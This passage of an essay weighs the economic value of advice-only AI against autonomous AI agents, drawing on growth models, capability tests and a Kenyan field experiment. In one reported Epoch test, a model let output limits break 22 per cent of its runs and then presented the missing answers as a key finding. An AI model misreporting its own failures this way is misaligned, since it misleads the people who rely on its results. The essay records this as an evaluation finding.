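If γ stays the same from round to round and the worker does not mind waiting, the average number of improvements attempted is γ/(1 − γ). Someone who spots the next improvement half the time attempts one on average, while someone who spots it 80 per cent of the time attempts four. A tool that adds £100 to the net benefit of each attempt is worth £100 to the first person and £400 to the second. In this model, better opportunity judgement always makes a tool more valuable.

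Payoff judgement has a less certain effect. The paper's example is a doctor who diagnoses a patient with help from an AI and then needs to find a treatment. Suppose the right treatment is worth 100 and the wrong one does 50 of harm. Raising the accuracy of diagnosis from 70 to 90 per cent, with the doctor's effort unchanged, adds 30 per patient if the doctor can always identify a treatment for the diagnosed condition, but only 6 if the doctor can do so a fifth of the time.

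But people may cut their effort so much that they succeed less often. If the AI saves each doctor an hour but accuracy falls from 70 to 65 per cent, the doctor who always finds a treatment loses 7.5 per patient, while the one who seldom does loses only 1.5. The tool is therefore worth less to the doctor with better payoff judgement.

The model supports the reply to the bottleneck argument less directly than its vocabulary suggests. Agrawal and colleagues conclude from the medical example that hospitals should give diagnostic AI first to doctors with the knowledge and authority to act on it, and that more staff may need the right to prescribe. The formula treats a nurse who knows which drug a patient needs but may not prescribe it the same as a doctor who does not know what to prescribe. A low α can therefore mean either that judgement is scarce or that someone is unable to act, and critics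 argue that this inability limits the value of advice.

"Implementation" in the paper also covers more than "execution" does in the debate about advice-only AI. It includes calculations, drawings and, in the medical example, the diagnosis. An AI that never acts can already do much of that work. The model gives a good reason to expect judgement to become more valuable as tools improve, but it does not compare the value of information with the value of cheaper execution.

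### Who gains from better tools

To study inequality, the paper assumes that the chance of success is √(se + θ) and that a unit of effort costs one unit of value. As long as a worker still puts in some effort, the net benefit of an attempt is then

α²Δ²s/4 + θ/s

The second term is the tool's contribution, which is larger for less skilled workers. Suppose a successful improvement is worth one unit of value, or £1,000, and two workers always know how to use one. Without a tool, the fully skilled worker nets £250 per attempt and a worker with half the skill nets £125. A weak tool, with θ at 0.04, raises these figures to £290 and £205. Under this formula, both workers reduce their effort by just enough to cancel the tool's help, so they succeed no more often than before and benefit only from the effort they save.

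With θ at 0.25, neither worker needs to put in any effort and both net £500, so the difference in skill no longer matters. Differences in judgement still matter, and they now make a larger difference in money. If one fully skilled worker attempts one improvement on average and another attempts four, the tool widens the gap between them from £750 to £1,500, although the second still earns four times as much as the first. A worker who knows how to use only half of the successes now nets £250 per attempt, compared with £500 for one who can use them all.

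Agrawal and colleagues conclude that inequality can first fall and then rise as tools improve, if workers' skills vary enough compared with their ability to spot opportunities. Their proof shows inequality rising at θ = 1, where √(se + θ) is at least one and so no longer makes sense as a probability. The worked example shows the same two tendencies with much weaker tools, but the formula is too simple to predict when wages would start to diverge in practice.

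The evidence for the second phase is thin. Agrawal and colleagues describe a university debating competition in which an experimenter gave an AI tool to randomly chosen debaters. The tool made weaker debaters clearer and improved stronger debaters' credibility, rhetoric and refutation. They suggest that it replaced implementation skill and amplified judgement, though clarity may also require judgement. In most of the studies they review, AI narrowed the gap between workers. One exception is an experiment in Kenya, where AI business advice did not help the weakest firms.

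Tools may also change who is in charge. Economists have long studied knowledge hierarchies, in which workers pass hard problems up to experts. In the paper's version, a tool narrows the gap in how well colleagues carry out the work, so control should move from the best implementers towards those with the best judgement. Further improvement can reverse this shift, because once almost every attempt succeeds, small differences in skill or coordination may decide who should be in charge.

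### When automation beats a person with a tool

Agrawal and colleagues also use the model to ask when a firm should remove the person altogether. They assume that an automated system needs its judgement fixed in advance, so it misses some of the opportunities and good uses that a person would notice on the spot.

These losses compound. Suppose a person spots the next improvement 80 per cent of the time and an automated system is nine tenths as good at both kinds of judgement. The system attempts 2.6 improvements on average, compared with the person's four, and gets 90 per cent as much value from each success. If its attempts succeed as often as the person's, it produces 58 per cent as much value overall. A system that costs nothing to run is still the better choice when the person's effort costs more than 42 per cent of the value they produce.

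The paper concludes from this that better cognitive tools may make firms less likely to automate, because they raise the value of the people using them. Gwern claims the opposite, that firms gain more from removing people as AI improves. The two disagree mainly because the paper assumes that the person's tool improves while the automated system's judgement stays fixed, and defines that judgement as never exceeding the person's. But if the same AI model can work as either an adviser or an agent, any progress in its judgement improves both. Once the agent equals a person in judgement and succeeds as often, firms do better to use the agent as soon as it is cheaper.

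### Better instructions for manual workers

Physical work is a harder test for the reply, because an advice-only AI leaves all of it to people. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates that AI could raise physical output about tenfold by guiding human workers, without any new robots. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. In the scenario it describes, workers carry phones or other sensors with cameras and microphones, and an AI watches the work and advises each person as they go. The AI also uses the data to improve whole factories and coordinates large numbers of people on complicated projects.

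| Source of the gain | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2x | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | about 3x | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | about 2x | People leave cognitive work that AI now does |

The three factors multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round down. The last factor comes from adding workers rather than from advice, and it may be too high. One reader of the estimate pointed out that manual workers far outnumber knowledge workers worldwide, so the manual workforce would not double even if every knowledge worker moved into manual work. Without that factor, the estimate is about sixfold.

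Even the sixfold gain would require advice to close the whole gap between average and best. Some firms are more productive because they own better machines or are next to a port, which advice to staff can't change. The first two factors also overlap somewhat, because well-run firms tend to attract good workers. If advice closed half of each gap, workers would produce 1.5 times as much and firms twice as much, for a threefold total gain.

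The risk researcher David Manheim objected that the estimate could be too low because it assumes a normal distribution of worker productivity, in which very few people are far above average. In a fat-tailed distribution, the best workers might be many times as productive as the average, which would leave more room for AI to raise everyone else's productivity. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, replied that studies usually find roughly normal distributions, with clear exceptions mainly in elite knowledge work. Manheim answered that most studies measure kinds of performance that could not show a fat tail. Even if he is right, a larger gap matters only if advice can close it. For example, a novice sheep shearer who knew what a champion does with each stroke would still lack the champion's physical skill.

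Davidson and Hadshar call the increase a "one-time gain". A sixfold rise equals about 90 years of growth at 2 per cent a year, but it stops when people are working as efficiently as they can. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to take over after that. They tentatively estimate that with today's physical technology and abundant AI to control the machines, the number of robots could double in about a year. At that pace, a robot workforce would grow sixfold in about 2.6 years and keep growing. If these estimates are even roughly right, limiting AI to advice would reduce physical production a little at first and a great deal later.

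The scheme also involves more than advice in the ordinary sense. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI systems to eventually direct production, with people supplying the physical labour. Workers who must follow each instruction as it arrives still carry out every action, but they no longer decide what to do. A factory run this way would show that human execution is not much of a bottleneck, but not that AI is worth as much when people make the decisions.

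### Whether AI has good judgement to offer

Even if judgement and information are scarcer than execution, advice-only AI is valuable only if it can supply them. In the example of the two sites, an AI that picks correctly 59 per cent of the time adds 9 if the directors would otherwise guess, the same gain as from the cheaper execution. If the directors could have chosen correctly 70 per cent of the time on their own, deferring to that AI would leave them 11 worse off.

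Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tested models on tasks from its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning research. Each model received about as much background as a new employee, had its own workspace and Google account, and got one attempt without human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65 per cent of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. They did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgement. Mantell and Stewart's examples of tasks needing judgement are designing informative experiments and interpreting results.

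One of the failures would be particularly dangerous in an adviser. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only that conclusion would have had no obvious reason to doubt it.

The next round, in November, included newer models. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Hong and colleagues wrote that Epoch had already handed part of one simpler job, making basic charts, to AI because the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt.

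The models' weakness at interpreting results is a problem for the reply, because deciding which finding matters clearly requires the judgement that is supposed to be scarce. But Epoch tested whether models could finish a job alone. A person with good judgement might still get a lot from a report that included the important result but emphasised something else. The results therefore count more against models as agents than as advisers. The test was also small, and Epoch's own staff set the standard, which included matching the organisation's chart style.

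*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a second Epoch test, in which AI agents could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time but had to find their own ideas. They tried to invent a method of training AI as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. The best result achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement. Human execution cannot explain the shortfall, because the agents ran their own experiments. The result is some of the better evidence that ideas can be scarcer than execution, at least in this kind of research.

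Other tests suggest that AI is better at working out how to answer a question than at choosing one. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Their advice would therefore be very useful to someone who already has a good question. Hall and Myers also cite a more favourable analysis of "experimental research taste", according to which AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts.

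METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found a similar split when it added longer and more open-ended tasks to its earlier tests, as reported in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of the tasks that leading models could complete in the earlier tests doubled every four months, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The likely reason for the gap, according to the Newsroom America article, is that developers can train models by trial and error when a program can check the answer, but this is much harder when success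 is vague or takes years to confirm, as with a new direction for research.

Training on expert opinions may partly solve this problem. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, reports that 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. Existing AI evaluators agreed only weakly with the scientists. A fairly small model trained on the ratings did up to 27 per cent better than the leading models and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. But the scientists tended to favour ideas like their own and to value plausibility over novelty. An adviser trained to agree with them would help a laboratory avoid implausible projects but might also steer it away from unfamiliar ideas worth trying.

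Sometimes an adviser answers the question correctly but leaves out the most valuable information. In one case from *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI on tax work by Surge AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, a woman who had moved out of her flat in August 2024 asked whether selling in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. The AI correctly concluded that either date would meet the residence requirement for excluding up to $250,000 of her gain from tax. But it did not mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale fell through or was delayed. At a tax rate of 15 per cent, missing that deadline could cost her as much as $37,500. If the same AI had also listed the flat and answered buyers, it would have saved her some work, but she still would not have learned about the deadline from it.

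## Economic models that compare advising AI with acting AI

The examples so far assume that the rest of the economy stays the same. But if AI can do part of a job, people may move to other jobs, wages change, and firms decide how many computers to buy. A few economists have modeled whole economies with some of these responses. Two of the models compare AI that advises with AI that acts, and a third estimates how much growth the United States would have lost if machines had stopped taking over new tasks.

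### Workers, solvers and idle computers

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) builds on the economist Luis Garicano's theory of knowledge hierarchies, in which firms send only the hard problems up to experts because experts have little time and cannot easily write down what they know. For example, a junior lawyer drafts most contracts alone and asks a partner when a clause looks odd.

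The model works as follows:

1. Each person has a level of knowledge, z, between 0 and 1, and enough time for one piece of work.
2. Each piece of work contains a problem whose difficulty is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Someone who knows enough to solve it produces one unit of output, and anyone else produces nothing. A person with a z of 0.6 therefore succeeds 60 per cent of the time.
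3. A worker who gets stuck can ask a "solver". Each question takes up a fraction h of the solver's time, even if the solver doesn't know the answer.

Workers with knowledge z get stuck with probability 1 − z, and each question takes a fraction h of the solver's time, so one solver can support 1/(h(1 − z)) workers. If h and z are both 0.5, a solver can support four workers. With a solver whose knowledge is 0.9, those four produce 3.6 units, compared with 2.9 if all five people worked alone.

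In Ide and Talamàs's model, firms can rent computing power to run AI. Each unit runs one copy of the AI, and all copies have the same knowledge. The model compares an AI that can either do work itself or answer questions with one that can only answer questions. Because both AIs have the same knowledge, the difference in output is the gain from autonomy. Ide and Talamàs also assume that there is more computing power than people can use for advice, and more work than people and computers could do together.

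Their Proposition 6 covers the advice-only case:

- Total output is strictly higher if the AI can act.
- The least knowledgeable people earn most with advice-only AI. They earn less if the AI can act, and also less if there is no AI.
- The most knowledgeable people earn more if the AI can act than if it only advises.
- Advice-only AI leaves some people worse off than they were without AI.

These comparisons of earnings assume that the AI knows enough to be worth consulting. If it doesn't, nobody uses it as an adviser and wages don't change.

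Output is higher when AI can act because people have a limited number of questions to ask. If AI can only advise, the computers not needed to answer those questions sit idle. This surplus drives the rent on computing power down to zero, which makes advice free. If AI can act, a firm that uses a computer for advice gives up what that computer could have produced, so advice has a price.

Ide and Talamàs illustrate their results with an economy in which people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1, each question takes half a solver's time, and the AI's knowledge is 0.85. Solving their equations for this case gives the following incomes, in units of output:

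| Person | No AI | Advice-only AI | AI that can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least knowledgeable (z = 0) | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Most knowledgeable (z = 1) | 1.58 | 1.24 | 2.00 |

In this model, a person who knows nothing but gets free advice from an AI succeeds as often as the AI and keeps everything they produce. If the AI can act, half of that output pays for computing power. The most knowledgeable person used to earn a living by answering questions, so a free AI adviser competes with them. An AI that can act is more like cheap junior staff, and one expert can supervise 13 copies of it.

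In the same example, total output per person is 0.69 without AI and 0.87 with advice-only AI, a gain of 26 per cent. With acting AI, output depends on the number of computers. To guarantee a surplus, Ide and Talamàs use a condition that requires about 2.2 copies of the AI per person, and at that level output is at least 2.6. Acting AI therefore produces at least about three times as much as advice-only AI, mainly because machines outnumber people in the workforce by more than two to one.

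Most real systems fall between the two extremes. Ide and Talamàs mention Harvey, a legal AI that reviews documents without a lawyer's help but cannot argue in court. They expect the practical effects to lie between their two cases, and they leave measuring the trade-off between output and inequality to later research.

### A simplification without teams

Oddly, people in the model who know slightly less than the AI don't consult it. Someone with knowledge of 0.8 gets stuck a fifth of the time, and an AI with knowledge of 0.85 could help in only a quarter of those cases. Firms in the model can pass a problem on only once, so this person asks a human expert instead. Ide and Talamàs note that, without such limits, everyone who knows less than the AI would rise towards its level.

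That suggests a simplification in which there are no teams and advice is free. Each person works alone, and anyone who knows less than the AI succeeds as often as the AI does. Knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so average output without AI is 0.5. With an adviser of knowledge a, a fraction a of people produce a each, and the rest produce (1 + a)/2 on average. Average output is then

a² + (1 − a)(1 + a)/2 = (1 + a²)/2

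An adviser with knowledge of 0.85 raises output from 0.5 to 0.86. A perfect adviser raises it to 1, so advice can at most double output.

If the AI can also act, each extra copy adds 0.85 to output. One copy per person brings output to 1.71, and ten bring it to 9.36. Making the 0.85 adviser perfect adds only 0.14 per person, about a sixth of what a firm gains by running one more copy of the imperfect AI.

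The limit of two comes from assuming that every piece of work is worth the same and takes the same time. Under that assumption, advice can improve people's chances of success, but it can't lead them to more valuable work, which was the main benefit of advice for the mining company choosing a valley. If the adviser also steered people to work worth three times as much, the limit would be six times the original output.

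The gain from acting AI depends just as heavily on an unlimited supply of worthwhile work. If there were only two pieces of work per person, output could never exceed 2, however many computers there were. Ide and Talamàs extended the model to this case and found that everyone who knew less than the AI would become unemployed.

### The RAND model of tools and agents

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) estimated how much faster an economy would grow with AI agents than with AI tools. The two scenarios, "Tool World" and "Agent World", start from the same point in 2025 and run until 2045.

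In the tool economy, output is

Y = K^α (A L)^(1 − α)

where K is the stock of machines and buildings, L is the number of human workers, and A is the level of technology. The exponent α is 0.35, a standard estimate. In the agent economy, output is

Y = K^α [A (L + ωN)]^(1 − α)

where N is the number of AI agents and ω is the number of human workers that each agent equals, between 1 and 10.

In the model, technology improves through research, which gets harder as knowledge accumulates. Tools raise each human researcher's output by 10 to 90 per cent. Agents do research themselves, and each does the work of 1 to 20 human researchers. The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the economy buys. Spending on hardware ranges from 0.3 to 10 per cent of GDP a year, and the price of hardware falls by 15 per cent a year until it reaches a hundredth of its 2025 level. From some date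 between 2026 and 2030, the number of agents may also start to grow faster than the amount of hardware.

Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations, each with different values drawn from these ranges.

| Economy | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tools | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agents | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

The agent economy grew faster than the tool economy by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year (median 2.6). In about 2 per cent of runs, the tool economy grew faster, by roughly 0.1 points. Sytsma explains that agents in those runs were few and inefficient. Judging by the equations, another reason seems to be that human researchers in the agent economy don't get the boost from tools, so with very few agents the economy does less research. A real economy with agents could presumably use the tools as well.

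Sytsma describes the agent economy in 2045 as "nearly four times" the size of the tool economy in the preface, 3.6 times in the key findings and roughly three times in the conclusion. In the detailed results, the agent economy is 3.55 times the size of the tool economy, which rounds to 3.6, and 3.68 times the size of the economy without AI, which may explain "nearly four". Three looks like a loose rounding, although an economy growing at 5.8 per cent a year does roughly triple in 20 years.

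All three figures are poor guides to a typical run, because a few explosive runs pull up the average. In some of these explosive runs, the agent economy ended up several orders of magnitude larger than the tool economy. In a set of 1,000 runs, one run with a thousandfold gap adds 1 to the average. At the median growth rates of 4.6 and 2 per cent, the agent economy would be only about 1.65 times as large as the tool economy after 20 years.

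The gap also opens late, which lowers its present value. Sytsma calculated how much extra value the tool economy would need, from safety or other benefits the model omits, for a planner to be indifferent between the two economies. With future output discounted at 8 per cent a year, a planner who hardly minds risk would want 23 per cent more output, worth 2.8 times 2025 GDP. A very cautious planner would want 10 per cent more, worth 1.2 times 2025 GDP. These amounts count only the years to 2045, and rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP if the difference in growth continues after that.

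### How much of the RAND result is assumed

Sytsma calls the agent economy's faster growth "unsurprising", because human population growth limits the tool economy by design but does not limit the agent economy. The difference comes from the term L + ωN, which makes agents perfect substitutes for people. If there are ten agents for every worker and each equals one person, the economy has 11 times as much labour and no tasks that only a person can do. Under the constant-elasticity formula with σ at 0.3, by contrast, an unlimited supply of agents for half of all tasks would raise output by only 35 per cent if people stayed in their old jobs. Sytsma acknowledges that AI now in use seems to complement workers more than it replaces them, and that growth in the agent economy would probably be much lower if this continued.

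The tool economy has the opposite problem, because its tools help only researchers. In the RAND model, a nurse or builder with an excellent adviser produces no more than before until a researcher discovers something useful. The tenfold estimate for AI-directed manual labour may be too high, but the model assumes that advice has no direct benefit for such workers. The 3 per cent gain in the tool economy is therefore a poor estimate of the value of advice-only AI.

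The tools are also less intelligent than the agents. Sytsma defines the tools as specialised systems, while the agents can do any job at least as well as a person. The comparison therefore changes both how general the AI is and whether it may act. A general AI that could answer any question but not act, which is roughly what the designers of Scientist AI have in mind, fits neither scenario.

This matters a great deal for research. In the model, the rate of new discoveries is proportional to research effort, and technology initially improves by about 0.9 per cent a year. The best tool Sytsma allows would raise this to about 1.7 per cent. An adviser that made every researcher ten times as productive would raise it to about 9 per cent at first, although the rate would fall as ideas became harder to find. I doubt that advice alone could achieve this in fields where people spend most of their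 time running experiments. But the model rules it out by assumption, while allowing each agent to do the work of up to 20 researchers.

The number of agents that a unit of computing power can run affected the results most, and it is one of the values that Sytsma labels "highly speculative". The modeled agent economy also has no accidents, mass unemployment or power shortages. Sytsma presents the estimate as an upper bound on the economic benefit of agents, and it makes more sense as that than as a measure of the gain from autonomy.

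### Freezing automation in 1950

Instead of assuming what future agents can do, Jones and Tonetti looked at what past machines did. Their estimate that American businesses would have lost at least 87 per cent of later productivity growth by giving machines no new tasks after 1950 comes from a short equation:

productivity growth = s × (machines' improvement − people's improvement) + everything else

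Here s is the share of income that goes to the owners of machines and other capital. Improvement means how much better machines or people get each year at the tasks they already do. Productivity means total factor productivity, the part of output that extra workers and equipment don't explain. Since 1950, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Everything else, including people's own improvement, has added almost nothing to productivity.

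If machines get better at a fixed set of tasks, those tasks become cheap and account for a shrinking share of total spending. In reality, machines kept taking on new tasks, so their share of income was 42 per cent by 2023. Jones and Tonetti calculate that this share would have fallen almost to zero if the set of tasks had been frozen. Further improvements in the machines would then have contributed almost nothing, and annual productivity growth would have been 1.0 percentage point lower than the actual 1.2 per cent. Over 73 years, productivity would have risen by at most about 12 per cent, instead of rising to 2.4 times its original level.

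The percentage depends on the assumed elasticity of substitution. It drops to 57 if the elasticity is 0.1 instead of 0.3, and rises to 134 if it is 0.5, which would mean that productivity fell. The estimate has also changed between drafts. In January, Jones and Tonetti estimated that "essentially all" of the growth would have disappeared. A summary of their February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributed "around half" of past growth to automation, though it referred to economic growth as a whole, not only productivity. The losses are also smaller for some industries: 28 per cent in agriculture since 1950, and 20 per cent in computers and 50 per cent in retail since 1987.

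An advice-only economy would resemble this frozen one because the machines would keep getting better at their part of the work while people did the rest. As the advice improved, its value would depend more and more on how fast people could act on it.

But the freeze is much stricter than a rule against AI agents. According to the task labels that Jones and Tonetti used, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and about four fifths by 2023. The freeze therefore takes nearly half of all tasks away from the machines that do them today, including machines with no AI. An advice-only rule would leave those machines running and let engineers use AI's advice to design machines that take over more tasks from people, such as picking soft fruit. Under the freeze, machines can improve only at the tasks they already did in 1950.

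The frozen economy also has nothing like advice, because computers in the model don't make people better at the tasks they still do themselves. Yet the equation implies that once the machines' share of income is close to zero, each extra percentage point of improvement in people's own work adds a full point to productivity growth. Advice that made people 1 per cent better at their remaining tasks every year would therefore make up for the entire loss. At that rate, their productivity would double in about 70 years, which is far less than the gain predicted for AI-directed labour.

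### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti also used their model to simulate two possible futures. In both, automation makes the economy richer, a richer economy spends more on research, and research leads to more automation. In the first, machines improve at the pace they have kept across private business since 1950. In the second, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

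| Source | Slow future: income in 2060 compared with trend | Fast future: growth in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| January draft | 19% higher | – |
| March draft | 13% higher | 9.6% a year |
| May slides | 15% higher | 13.0% a year |

The May figures come from slides for a talk by Jones, who calls the fast future "Moore's Law Everywhere" after the long-running rise in the power of computer chips. In that future, incomes in 2040 are 3.2 times what they would have been on the old trend. The model seems to have changed again since March, because in July Bayesian Investor gave the elasticity as 0.2 instead of 0.3.

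For each speed, Jones and Tonetti tried three assumptions about the last few tasks. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes. If people always have to do 3 per cent of the tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 per cent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. In the intermediate case, the human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and growth at the slow speed eventually climbs to about 19 per cent a year.

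The three paths at the slow speed are almost identical for the next 75 years. Keeping 3 per cent of tasks for people may cost nothing for several generations if machines would have reached those tasks last anyway. An advice-only rule would reserve a much larger share, including tasks software can already do, such as sending emails and placing orders. At the fast speed, the last few tasks matter much sooner. In the March draft, income at that speed becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of them.

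Coey (2026) responded to the January draft in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, writing that the draft's ingredients would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago. In the draft's model, each new idea improves machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern. Coey expects companies to aim their research at the bottlenecks instead, because that is where the profit is. He also suggests adding "digital workers", whose numbers can grow with investment, to the people and machines that do each task. He adds that people and machines might do the bottleneck tasks together, so that better machines make people more productive.

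Adding digital workers to the model would bring in the assumption that drives the RAND result and make autonomy look more valuable. Autonomy would look less valuable if the model included joint work, because an adviser could then speed up the tasks that hold back the economy. Coey didn't build either version, and he concedes that suggesting extensions to a model is much easier than making them work.

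Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030. Things like energy, rather than human labor, would then limit output, and the elasticity of substitution between human and machine tasks would no longer matter. His 2030 date rests on the large assumption that AI's rapid progress at computer-based tasks will carry over to physical ones. If he is right, an advice-only rule would become more expensive just as robots arrived, because the rule would be the only reason people were still a bottleneck.

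### One-time gains and lasting growth

Some gains in these models raise output once, after which the economy grows at its old rate. Others raise the growth rate itself, so the gap in output widens every year. Jones and Tonetti's example of unlimited cognitive work is a one-time gain of about 19 per cent, equal to about nine years of growth at 2 per cent. If growth instead rose from 2 to 3 per cent, output would take about 18 years to get 19 per cent above where 2 per cent growth would have put it, but after 50 years it would be 63 per cent above.

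A one-time gain in output can look like a lasting increase in growth while it is arriving. If advice gradually doubled output over 20 years, it would add about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth, nearly as much as agents add in the average RAND simulation. Growth would then return to its old rate. Growth rates through 2045 are therefore not enough to distinguish the two cases, so a comparison that stops there must also examine what causes the growth.

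In most growth models, advice to researchers doesn't permanently raise the growth rate, even though discoveries build on each other, because ideas get harder to find. Jones and Tonetti assume that the growth rate of ideas is proportional to R/Q³, where R is research effort and Q is the stock of existing ideas. Suppose advice makes all research ten times as productive, and ignore the extra research that a richer economy could afford. Ideas at first accumulate ten times as fast. Once the stock is 2.15 times what it would have been without the advice, Q³ is ten times as large, and the growth rate is back to its original level.

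Research effort has to keep increasing to keep growth higher. Firms can increase it with AI agents by buying more computers every year, whereas the number of human researchers grows slowly. An AI adviser could have the same effect as long as it kept making researchers more productive. But eventually researchers would spend nearly all their time on the parts of research that only people were allowed to do, and better advice would hardly speed up that work.

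Agents face a similar limit if they can't do everything. Jones argues that growth speeds up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. The RAND simulations have a comparable threshold. By 2045, the agent economy's annual growth rate was at least 25 percentage points higher than the tool economy's where agents made up at least 90 per cent of researchers, but only marginally higher where they made up less than a quarter. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if people must always do even 3 per cent of tasks, the whole benefit of automation is a one-time gain, though an enormous one that takes many decades to arrive. Letting AI act raises growth permanently in that model only if the share of work that needs a person keeps shrinking towards zero, and that share would include any decisions people refused to hand over.

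## Field experiments that gave businesses and workers advice

The growth models assume that good advice leads directly to better work. Field experiments can test this by comparing people who receive advice with people who don't. Most of these experiments measure the benefit of advice over no advice. They can't measure the gain from autonomy, because none of the advisers in them were also free to act. Two older experiments, which used human consultants and specialists instead of AI, come closer because some of the businesses also had help carrying out the work.

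### An AI adviser for small businesses in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested an AI adviser on 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, including farms, food stalls and internet cafés. The typical owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. Profits averaged about 19,550 Kenyan shillings a month, or roughly $120.

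The experiment ran from May to November 2023. After three rounds of surveys, the researchers gave 322 randomly chosen owners a GPT-4 adviser they could message on WhatsApp. It answered each business question with three to five numbered suggestions, and owners could type a number to learn more about that suggestion.

The other 318 owners got links to business guides from the International Labour Organization. The guides were meant as a placebo, since people rarely read such material. In *Short Messages Fall Short for Micro-Entrepreneurs*, Mehmood (2024) offered business training by text message to a random selection of 4,700 Kenyan owners. Otis and colleagues cite this work as evidence that sending fixed training material does not improve performance. In their own experiment, only one owner mentioned the guides when describing changes to the business.

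Over the next two months, the adviser had no detectable effect on average sales and profits. The estimate was a gain of 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. Relative to the control group's monthly profits, that range runs from a loss of about 7 per cent to a gain of about 17 per cent. The experiment therefore rules out a transformative average effect, but not a gain that most owners would have welcomed.

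Some owners in the control group may also have been getting advice from AI. Before the experiment, 36 per cent of all participants said they used ChatGPT at least once a week. But *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' article about the study in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, says 80 per cent had never used any such tool. The two figures can't both be right. If the first is correct, the experiment partly compared one source of AI advice with another.

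The researchers planned from the start to analyse separately the businesses that were performing above and below the median before the experiment. According to the version published in *Management Science*, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the adviser made the weaker half perform nearly 10 per cent worse and may have made the stronger half perform more than 15 per cent better. In an earlier draft, the estimated loss was 8 per cent.

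The evidence for the loss is stronger than the evidence for the gain. After correcting for the number of tests they ran, Otis and colleagues report p-values of 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain, so only the loss is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

### Why the same advice helped some owners and hurt others

In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues thought the questions explained the result, because weaker performers seemed to ask for help with harder tasks. They later dropped that explanation. In the published analysis, stronger and weaker performers asked questions of similar length about similar topics. The median user in each group sent only eight or nine messages and received 15 pieces of advice. The researchers also trained a program to predict from an owner's questions whether the business was in the stronger or weaker half. It was right 49 per cent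 of the time, slightly less often than if it had always named the larger group.

Weaker and stronger performers used the advice differently. Among weaker performers, 41 per cent of those without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes to their business. The adviser raised that share by about 12 percentage points. Stronger performers with the adviser were more likely to describe unusual changes that suited their own business. For example, the owner of an internet café began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner introduced a new detergent.

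Otis and colleagues conclude that weaker performers picked generic suggestions that cut their prices or raised their costs without bringing in enough new customers. This fits the evidence, but without the adviser, stronger performers mentioned discounts and advertising more often than weaker ones did (55 per cent compared with 41), and the adviser raised the weaker group's figure only to about 53 per cent. Discounts therefore can't be a mistake in themselves. The explanation works only if weaker performers used them in the wrong circumstances, which the text of the surveys doesn't show.

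Otis and colleagues describe the difference as one in how owners selected and implemented advice, but they can't separate the two, so it is also unclear how much of the trouble came from judgement and how much from execution. An owner might choose a discount because it seems wise, or because it takes five minutes, whereas repairing phones takes tools and training. In the second case, the difficulty of execution affects which advice people choose.

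One of the published conversations shows both problems. A milk seller in Nairobi, whose business was in the weaker half, asked what else to sell. The adviser suggested several products, and the seller decided to explore cheese and yoghurt. Later, the seller reported that there was no reliable supplier and that customers didn't like the new products. The adviser recommended online directories, trade shows and a customer survey. By the next question, the seller had given up on yoghurt. An AI agent could have contacted suppliers and perhaps found a good one, but that wouldn't have made customers like the yoghurt.

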